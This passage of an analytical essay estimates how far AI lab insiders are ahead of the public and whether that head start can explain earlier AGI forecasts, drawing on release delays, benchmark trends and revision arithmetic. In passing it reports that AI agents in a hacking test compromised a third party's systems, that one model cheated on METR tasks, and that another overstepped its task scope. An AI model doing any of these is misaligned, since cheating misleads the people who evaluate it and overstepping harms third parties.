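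Proofs are also a poor way to measure a lead in months. With a benchmark, researchers can test a later public model on the same kind of problem that an earlier internal model solved. They can't do that with the Riemann hypothesis, because any model trained from now on may have the proof in its training data. The date of an announcement also doesn't show when the model could first do the work. Staff at OpenAI must have had their model for some time before 6 October to produce 722 manuscripts, but that could have been two weeks or six months.

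The insiders' statements don't include the missing numbers, and "far more powerful" could describe gaps of many sizes. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on Epoch AI's index, and someone who had used both might well call the later model far more powerful. At 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress. If Mills's sources meant a difference of that size, the lead they described was about twice as long as the wait for Fable 5. They may have meant a larger difference, or may have been thinking mainly of mathematics and hacking. They were also speaking about safety, and people alarmed by a model have reason to emphasize the most striking things it has done. On the other hand, two dozen people are a lot of witnesses, and they described the same problem at two competing companies.

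Another reason to think that release dates understate the lead is that a wait can be measured only once the public has caught up, so any average of past waits leaves out the models that labs hold back longest. OpenAI's mathematics model, for example, had been unreleased for at least seven weeks when Huxiu's article appeared, and its wait had not ended. If the companies do decide to keep their best models private permanently, the average past wait will be a poor guide to the lead.

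The autumn results make a larger lead in mathematics likely. Outside mathematics, the evidence for a lead of much more than a few months is mostly what unnamed people told one reporter, though they may be right.

### The lag for researchers who use open-weight models

So far the comparison has been with the best model that anyone can use, but many academics work mainly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can look inside such a model, alter it, and run the same version years later, which they can't do with a model that a company keeps on its own servers. However, open-weight models are behind the closed ones.

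Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

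The 5% rule favors open models. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher outright, the average gap grew to six months. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. On private benchmarks, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind in 2026.

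Results for particular skills mostly fall between these figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists research that found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months after testing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February on short, narrow tasks, and matched one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models seem to have narrowed the gap in cybersecurity. They have fallen further behind on Epoch AI's general index, where the gap averaged only three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

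These gaps start at the public release of a closed model. Insiders had it before then, so their lead over someone who uses only open-weight models is the gap plus that head start. For the head start, the table adds 3.5 months, the time from first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5.

| How the open-weight gap is measured | Open-weight gap | Total behind insiders |
|---|---|---|
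| Epoch AI's index, 5% rule | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| Epoch AI's index, higher score required | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 4 to 7 months | 7.5 to 10.5 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | 9.5 to 10.5 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 11.5 to 13.5 months |

The totals are rough. Mythos Preview had an unusually cautious release, and if its internal lead had been a more ordinary six to eight weeks, each total would be about two months lower. But the totals will be too low if the labs hold back their unreleased models of autumn 2026 for long.

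An academic in this position is at most about a year behind in what they can try themselves, but not necessarily in what they know, because they can read a system card the day it comes out. They can also pay to use closed models. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The longer lag matters mainly to people who trust their own experiments more than a company's benchmark scores, as many researchers do. At the recent pace, a year's progress is 14 points on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the gap between o1-mini and GPT-5.

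## Why labs release quickly or hold models back

Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026 or kept it in-house for good, so how long the public waited was the company's choice. Past waits are a guide to future ones only if companies keep making such choices for the same reasons, and fear of what the models could do became a much stronger reason to wait during 2026.

### Pressure to release

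An unreleased model loses commercial value the longer it is held back, because a rival may release something as good. Buck and Anders think this is why labs now release most models soon after training and testing them. They doubt that it would still make commercial sense for OpenAI to hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4.

Outside testers often get very little time. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of the model because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked, includes both cases. The longest recent testing window on the list is METR's for GPT-5, which opened four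 weeks before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. If Anthropic had followed that guideline with Opus 4.6, the public might have waited about three weeks longer.

Competition also makes companies reluctant to promise a pause. Anthropic once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities advanced beyond its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew the commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

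Labs also need money. Goldman (2026) points out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on the market, though the timing does not prove that this was Anthropic's motive. Anthropic also acknowledged that, "in order to launch Fable more quickly", it set the model's filters to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, even though this meant blocking some harmless ones.

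Leaks let outsiders learn about a model sooner, but usually not use it sooner. Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos Preview on 26 March, 30 days after Anthropic's staff started using it and 12 days before the company announced it. Readers learned that Anthropic considered the model a "step change", but they still could not try it. But in July 2025, a member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

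### Safety delays and restricted access

OpenAI's slower release of Astra is the best-documented safety delay. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, and that new safeguards had made it safe enough to release. A limited set of organisations got access two days later. Paying customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

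The first outside organisations got Astra 27 days after the August announcement. Staff had a head start of those 27 days plus however long they had been using the model before the announcement.

Some of the delay also held insiders back. Earlier in the summer, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had compromised a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to its research, and says the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

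If a company holds back a finished model for a month, outsiders fall a month further behind its staff. But if it stops training for a month, its staff also have to wait longer for a better model, and their lead over the public shrinks if rivals keep releasing models.

Later in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor expected in October, after internal tests found safety and alignment problems (Gizchina, *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. How much a cancelled release adds to the insiders' lead depends on how much the new model improved on the old one, because staff learn little about the future from private access to a small update.

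A company can also release a model to only some people. Nolan reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had no clear timeline for giving more people Mythos 5, the less restricted version needed for help with advanced security research, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

These delays will probably get longer as models improve, because each new ability to do harm needs its own safeguards. Past figures are more useful for estimating how long a lab will hold back an ordinary upgrade than a model that frightens its own staff.

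### Computing power and running costs

Labs can't use the chips that serve customers for research. A former frontier lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1,000,000 in salaries. If so, a lab would do better to keep a model for itself unless customers paid more than ten times what the computing power cost. The figures were only an illustration, but a lab short of chips might stop selling its best model for this reason, even if the sales were profitable.

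Running costs may have helped delay Mythos Preview. In leaked drafts quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. When Fable 5 came out in June, it cost twice as much to use as Anthropic's current Opus models.

Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors Anthropic had delayed Mythos because it lacked computing power. OpenAI is a competitor and has a reason to make this claim. Anthropic publicly attributed the delay to the danger of cyberattacks. The two explanations could both be true, but they matter differently for predicting the next delay, because more chips would relieve a shortage of computing power but would not make a dangerous model safer.

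### Protecting a model from rivals

Competitors can collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Fable 5's filters also screen for distillation attempts. As far as the public record shows, fear of distillation changed what customers received from Fable 5 but did not delay its release.

But filters may not be enough. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* suggests that companies cannot fully stop people from extracting a model's reasoning without making the model much less intelligent. If that is right, the only complete protection is to keep the model private. One PhD student in Field and colleagues' study expected labs to do roughly that, training a large model for themselves and selling cheaper models distilled from it.

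A model that is good at AI research is especially valuable to keep in-house. Google's engineers, for example, have used an internal-only coding assistant called Gemini for Google, trained on the company's proprietary data. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that automating scarce expertise such as AI development gives a company an advantage too valuable to give up. So although competition pushes labs to sell models that make good products, it also pushes them to withhold models that are good at AI research.

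Anthropic released Fable 5 but tried to hold back its help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. At launch, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the policy in the 319-page system card and objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and changed the policy, so an older model now answers these requests and the user is told.

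Anthropic said it made the rule to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Interconnects attributed the policy far more to protecting the company's competitive position. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for the same research. Either motive could have led to the same rule. Whatever the motive, insiders kept their lead in AI research after Fable 5 went on sale, even though their lead in most other work ended.

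### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues asked 25 interviewees about these decisions before any of the 2026 cases. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. On the narrower question of whether labs would release models capable of AI research, 20 gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave answers in between, three of them because they expected companies to differ.

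| Reason | Outcome it favours | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security, and stopping the technology from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for investment and revenue | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
| The company's business model and culture | Public release | 6 |
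| Customers' expertise in fields the lab doesn't know | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets get out anyway | Public release | 3 |

An interviewee could raise reasons on both sides, and did not necessarily find each one decisive. Still, the two most common reasons for secrecy concerned advantage and resources, and only six interviews raised security or the spread of the technology. In contrast, the longest waits of 2026 came with public warnings about hacking.

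The study also set a low bar, asking about models that could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier AI. Fable 5 probably clears that bar, and Anthropic sold the model with limits on that use. The study discusses a similar possibility, in which companies sell a weaker version and keep the full abilities for themselves. Asking which of a model's abilities a lab will release may therefore be more useful than asking whether the lab will release the model.

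Governments have so far restricted access to models, the opposite of what some interviewees expected. Seven interviews raised the idea that officials would stop labs from keeping such systems to themselves, and one lab researcher imagined an FBI raid. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later.

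By August, the Trump administration was also drafting a process for evaluating models before release. A review that began only once a model was ready for sale would extend internal models' calendar lead over public releases by the full length of the review. Rules can also give developers a reason to keep models secret. Kwon and Casper give the example of a proposed US federal law that would be enforced only for systems released outside the company, so a developer could avoid enforcement by keeping a model in-house.

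### How a fixed wait can hide a growing lead

Even if labs kept releasing models on the same schedule, insiders could get further ahead. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of research inside a lab by *s*, and the public waits *n* months for each model. Then:

progress contained in the wait, in months at the old pace = s × n

If AI progress ran at triple speed, a three-month wait before release would cover as much progress as nine months at the recent pace. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months. At triple speed it would rise by 10.5 points in three months, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

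| Wait | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, as for Mythos Preview's results | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifteen weeks, as for Fable 5 | 3.5 months | 5.3 months | 7 months | 10.5 months |
| Seven months, as for GPT-4 after pretraining | 7 months | 10.5 months | 14 months | 21 months |

These figures are in months of progress at the old pace. At the new, faster pace, a three-month wait is still three months of progress. The larger number matters to an outsider who learned the pace from earlier public models and expects the next one to be three months better, but is nine months behind. They would start to see the acceleration in public models about three months after it began, if the lab kept to its schedule.

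The table's totals also apply only if the speed-up lasted for the whole wait. If research speed tripled only halfway through a three-month wait, the total would be 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 months.

It is also easy to use too large a value for *s*, which has to describe progress as a whole. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that they expected tools that would make their coding five times faster. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of a project and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

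s = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding is half of the work and becomes five times faster, the overall speedup *s* is 1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7. A three-month wait would then contain five months of progress at the old pace, rather than the fifteen it would contain if all the work were five times faster. Slow experiments and scarce chips keep *s* low in the same way, and computing power came up as a limit on automated research in 11 of the 25 interviews.

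Buck Shlegeris, who drafted the post by Buck and Anders, thinks the wait before release could change too. While labs compete closely, he expects them to release sooner, which shrinks the insiders' advantage. But if AI speeds up one company's research enough to pull it well ahead of the others, that company will feel less pressure to release anything, so the wait would grow as research sped up. If a three-month wait doubled while the pace of research tripled, the wait would cover 18 months of progress at the old pace.

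The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. No lab had stayed far ahead of the others for long. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI believed Astra had overtaken Anthropic's most advanced models. Yet both companies held models back, mainly because they thought those models were dangerous. Close competition is therefore not enough to keep internal models from running far ahead of public releases.

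Shlegeris also expects public products to reveal less about the models behind them, because labs can make more money from finished applications than from direct access to a model. He says regulation might counteract this, and mentions California's SB 53, which requires regular reports on the risks of internal models. But companies submit these reports to state officials confidentially, as Kwon and Casper point out, so outside forecasters learn little from them.

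### Why this cannot justify the earlier forecasts

The argument about a growing lead is seriously limited as an explanation for the forecast gap, because it assumes that AI is already speeding up research a great deal, which is close to what is being forecast. Someone who expects automated AI research by 2028 should expect the lead to grow before then, but someone who expects it in the 2040s has no reason to, and the formula is no reason for them to change their mind.

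A head start explains even less about forecasts that insiders made before any large speed-up. In October 2025, when Altman set a target of March 2028, a three-month head start could contain nine months of progress at the old pace only if research had already tripled in speed. As late as June 2026, Anthropic had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. If the speed-up *s* was below 2, even the fifteen-week wait for Fable 5 contained less than seven months of progress at the old pace.

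An insider could still have had private evidence that *s* was starting to rise, for example if experiments that used to take a week were finishing in two days. That would be a good reason for an earlier forecast. But this evidence would be about the speed of the lab's own research, and an outsider could not learn that just by trying the same model three months later.

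## How far an early look can move a forecast

An outsider can usually try an insider's current model within a few months. For premise 3 to fail, that head start would have to justify forecasts that differ by years. An early look can change a forecaster's view of how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving. A mistake about the rate of improvement makes a forecast far less accurate than a mistake about current capability, but a few months of extra data seldom reveal much about that rate.

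METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, lets us estimate how far an early look can move a forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR records or estimates how long skilled people take to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate to find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI takes.

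### Current position and speed

If the horizon is H hours today and doubles every *d* months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) hours after *t* months. Setting that equal to a target H* and solving for *t* gives:

wait in months = d × log2(H* / H)

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and AI research counts as automated when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at four months per doubling and 49 months at seven months per doubling.

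If an insider has a model that is three months ahead, its horizon on the four-month trend is about 27 hours, and the wait from there is 25 months instead of 28. The wait is three months shorter whatever the doubling time. Three months is also the most the forecast could move, because an outsider who knows that labs run about three months ahead already expects a 27-hour model to exist, and hearing that it does would not change their forecast. By contrast, if two people disagree about whether the doubling time is four months or seven, their forecasts will be 21 months apart.

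A model moves the date further only if it beats the trend. To bring the date forward by *x* months, its horizon must be 2^(x/d) times what the forecaster expected, where *d* is the doubling time in months. At four months per doubling, moving the date by one year requires a horizon eight times longer than expected, so the insider would have to see about 215 hours instead of 27. An outsider who expects the same seven doublings to take 15 years is assuming about 26 months for each. To take ten years off that forecast, the unreleased model's horizon would have to be 25 times longer than expected, or about 430 hours instead of 17.

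Outsiders can already disagree widely about how fast AI is improving. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January, the doubling time depended heavily on which models it included.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for a 125-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 45 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 20 months |

Two outsiders with the same public data could therefore put the date two years apart just by starting their trend lines in different years.

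They could also choose different targets. Cotra pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that people usually split long projects into shorter pieces. If AI agents could do the same, a system that consistently handled 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, though Cotra doubted that this would fully work. Going from 16 hours to 80 takes only nine months if the horizon doubles every four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, gives a more demanding guess, that a six-month horizon would be enough to roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies, which is well short of automating it.

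The 16-hour starting point is also out of date. It was the longest horizon METR could measure reliably with its old tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new measurements of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is now about a working week, or 40 hours, and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at that rate, so the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in the middle of 2028.

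That is close to the dates from OpenAI and Clark, and it requires no private evidence. An outsider can reject it by expecting progress to slow, or by denying that a 2,000-hour horizon would amount to automated research. Early access to a slightly better model doesn't settle either question. On the second, Faisal notes that the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that depends on judgement.

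The same formula gives a rough idea of the pace of progress that respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were assuming in October 2023. METR's January figures give the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, about 15 doublings short of 2,000 hours. If a machine-learning paper required a 2,000-hour horizon, the respondents' 19-year wait would imply one doubling every 15 months. The long-run trend is more than twice as fast. The respondents could not have known this, since METR first published the measure in 2025. Still, seeing the next model three months early would have taken only three months off their 19 years.

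### What a few extra months reveal about speed

An early look at one model shows very little about how fast AI is improving, because each measurement is so uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. R&D World reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if it left them out. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, even though it had early access to the model and could read its raw reasoning.

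Measurement error can also be larger than a three-month lead. METR's method treats the human completion time for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without that assumption and found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that equals nearly five months of progress. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope of the trend line.

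So speed is easier to measure than position, but only over a long enough period. For evenly spaced measurements with the same amount of random noise in each, the uncertainty in the slope is approximately:

standard error of slope ≈ σ × √(12δ / S³)

Here σ is the noise in one measurement, δ is the time between measurements, and S is the whole period observed. A longer period helps in two ways. The points at either end are further apart, which makes the slope easier to see, and there are more points to average. Together these make the error fall in proportion to S to the power of 1.5. An insider who sees *n* months further ahead reduces it by:

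reduction = 1 − (S / (S + n))^1.5

| Age of the trend | Six weeks of early sight | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 46% | 65% |
| 12 months | 16% | 28% | 46% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% | 28% |
| 36 months | 6% | 11% | 21% |

On a two-year-old trend, three extra months of data reduce the error by about a sixth. METR's own estimates suggest that the real reduction is smaller. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's October figure as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. METR had added several newer models by then, but the interval was still 54 days wide. One likely reason is that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and testing more models on the same tasks does little to reduce it.

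An early look at unreleased models is most useful just after a trend has changed. METR's original report, in March 2025, noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. *METR Time Horizons* treats the January 2026 re-estimate as confirmation and puts the new doubling time at about 3.5 months instead of seven. In the illustration, that difference moves the forecast by two years. Outsiders could not be sure of the change during the ten months between the report and the re-estimate, so results from a few more models would have been very informative.

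But a recent change is hard to measure even with excellent access. In the autumn of 2026, METR had access to confidential evidence when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. Even after a year of the new trend, the interval ran from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Work that would have taken 28 months at the old pace would take 22 months at the bottom of that range and nine at the top.

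### The revision test

The limits on a head start don't depend on time horizons or any other benchmark. Suppose that an insider knows today exactly what an outsider will know in *n* months, and that they would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. The insider's forecast today must then be the forecast that the outsider will make in *n* months. If O(t) is the outsider's forecast at time *t* and I(t) is the insider's:

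I(t) = O(t + n)

forecast gap = O(t) − I(t) = O(t) − O(t + n)

The gap between them is therefore the revision that the outsider is about to make.

A rational forecaster cannot expect that revision to go in a particular direction. Let T be the true date and K(t) what the outsider knows at time *t*, so that O(t) is the average value of T given K(t). The law of iterated expectations says that averaging over everything one might learn leads back to the present average:

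E[O(t + n) | K(t)] = E[ E[T | K(t + n)] | K(t) ] = E[T | K(t)] = O(t)

Anyone who expects to give an earlier date next quarter has a reason to give an earlier date now. So an outsider should expect insiders' private evidence, averaged over everything it might show, to make the date neither earlier nor later.

How large might the gap be? Suppose that an outsider's revisions over a year have a standard deviation of two years, and that revisions in different months are independent. Variances then add up over time, so the standard deviation for three months is:

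2 × √(3/12) = 1 year

A five-year gap would be a shift of five standard deviations. If revisions were normally distributed, a shift at least that large towards earlier dates would happen about once in 3.5 million tries. They may not be, but Chebyshev's inequality applies to a distribution of any shape, and it limits the chance of a shift that large in either direction to 4%.

The two-year figure is an assumption, and it matters a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved that without some knowledge of scale, any sequence of changing expectations could be rational, however erratic. They also showed that the scale is set by the forecaster's uncertainty, because the expected total of their squared revisions equals the expected fall in the variance of their beliefs. Someone whose uncertainty about the date has a standard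 deviation of ten years starts with a variance of 100. A five-year revision adds 25 to the total of squared revisions, so on average they can make no more than four such revisions before they know the answer. Someone who starts out much less certain can rationally make more or larger revisions.

An early look has more trouble explaining a lasting gap than a large one. If insiders are three months ahead and the gap stays at five years, outsiders must bring their date forward by five years every quarter. After one year they would have moved it by 20 years, such as from 2047 to 2027. This follows from I(t) = O(t + n), with no assumption about the size or shape of revisions. It also holds for medians, which most forecasters publish, whereas the rule that revisions average zero applies only to mean dates and probabilities.

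Insiders also announce their forecasts, which should shorten the gap further. An outsider who believed that Altman's or Clark's date came from an honest reading of better evidence could adopt it without waiting for the model. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a general version of this. If two rational people start from the same beliefs, the first cannot reliably tell the second whether the second's future estimate will be higher or lower than the first's current one. An insider who says "you will agree with me when you see what I have seen" therefore gives a rational listener who trusts the insider and shares the same starting beliefs a reason to agree now. Public disagreement that lasts for years suggests that outsiders don't trust the insiders' reading, or that the two sides began with different assumptions.

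### When forecasts jump

The assumption of steady, moderate revisions is easy to challenge, because surveyed researchers have changed their forecasts abruptly. The even-odds date for the "every task" milestone moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, when it was 2060, and then moved to 2047 in the next fourteen months.

The change of sample does not seem to explain the 13-year shift. The 2022 survey covered researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, while the 2023 survey covered six venues. But where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from those two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest. The wording of the question doesn't explain the shift either. Even the wording that produced later dates in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

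Forecast dates have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave 2060, close to the 2058 figure from 2016. In another comparison with the 2016 survey, the date moved from 2062 to 2076.

The shift in researchers' forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may be the best case for the head-start explanation. The 2022 survey took place around when OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, and researchers answered the next one after seven months with the public model and almost a year with ChatGPT. An OpenAI employee who understood in 2022 what GPT-4 could do might have reached the later respondents' view well before they did. For a while, that employee could have had good reason to forecast dates many years earlier than the survey's.

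These surveys also suggest that two years is too low for the typical yearly revision. Changes of one year and 13 years over 7.2 years imply that yearly revisions have a standard deviation of √((1² + 13²) / 7.2), or about five years. Two changes are far too few for a good estimate, and some of the movement is survey noise, but five years is useful as a high estimate.

| Insiders' lead | Standard deviation of the gap if yearly revisions have one of 2 years | If they have one of 5 years |
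|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 months | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 months | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 12 months | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |

With the higher figure, a five-year gap from a three-month lead would be only two standard deviations, which is unusual but not astonishing. A 14-year gap, the difference between OpenAI's target and the survey's date for a machine-learning paper, would still be more than five standard deviations.

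A single discovery can also make a forecast jump. Suppose a lab is testing a new training method, and outsiders give it a 10% chance of working. Success would move their forecast of automated research nine years earlier, and failure would move it one year later. The two shifts cancel out on average, since 10% of nine years equals 90% of one year. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes this balance between a small chance of strong evidence in one direction and a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

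Insiders who learn the result three months early could then justifiably forecast a date nine years earlier than outsiders do. But nine times out of ten they would learn that the method had failed, and their date would be a year later than the outsiders'. Private experiments should therefore make lab staff slightly more pessimistic than the public most of the time, and occasionally much more optimistic. A head start gives no reason to expect them to be more optimistic year after year.

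Medians can make a jump look even larger. According to *METR Time Horizons*, some insiders have described their beliefs as having two peaks, with companies either reaching AGI soon, while they are rapidly buying more chips, or taking many more years. In an invented example, AGI arrives in either 2029 or 2045. An outsider who gives 2029 a 45% chance has a median of 2045. An insider with slightly more encouraging evidence, who gives it 55%, has a median of 2029. Their medians are 16 years apart, but their average dates differ by only 1.6 years. A modest piece of private evidence could therefore produce a large gap in published forecasts, but the gap would disappear once outsiders saw the same evidence and also gave 2029 more than a 50% chance.

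Cotra's forecasts from early 2026 show how much difference one model can make. On 14 January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March, Cotra expected the year to end above 100 hours. The forecast had risen fourfold in seven weeks, but that is only eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

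Yet Cotra's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of the year stayed at about 10%. Other forecasters had said in January that this was a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right again. Cotra thought automating research also required judgement and creativity, and AI still seemed worse than people at both. Someone who had seen the same model three months earlier might also have revised their forecast for software tasks a lot and their forecast for research only a little.

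### Slow updating and different assumptions

The revision test assumes that outsiders learn from a model as soon as they see it, but they may not. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, using a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets. If outsiders treat AI news the same way, they will overreact to a small benchmark gain and underreact to a method that changes the trend.

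The gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts could then outlast the head start that caused it. Suppose a discovery justifies moving the date forward by ten years, and outsiders close 25% of the remaining gap every three months. A year after they first see the evidence, the gap would still be 3.2 years. But outsiders would have had the model for a year by then, so the remaining gap would come from how they respond to the evidence rather than whether they have it. It is also unclear whether forecasters usually update too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that, on average, they changed their minds 20% more than the information justified.

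Some outsiders revise their forecasts very quickly after news about research inside a lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A week later, Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) described a strong update towards shorter timelines, because AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised and was improving faster. No new model had become available to Davidson that week.

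The assumption that both sides reason alike is weaker still. *Information Validates the Prior* proves that, under certain conditions, people who start from different beliefs each expect more informative evidence to bring the other's average estimate closer to their own starting point. Insiders can therefore rationally expect the next release to persuade doubters, while doubters expect it to disappoint insiders.

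Sharing all the evidence might not end the disagreement either. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, two people who watch the same endless series of signals may never agree if they are unsure how to interpret them. The dispute over whether systems that can do long coding tasks will go on to do research is similar, so both sides could use the same unreleased model every day without changing their forecasts.

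Old surveys can also make insiders look further ahead than they are. In October 2025, when Altman set the target of March 2028, the survey that gave 2042 was two years old. With a three-month head start, he had 27 months of information that the respondents had lacked. If yearly revisions have a standard deviation of five years, a forecast would typically change by 7.5 years over 27 months, compared with 2.5 years over the head start alone. Most of the extra information was public by the time he spoke.

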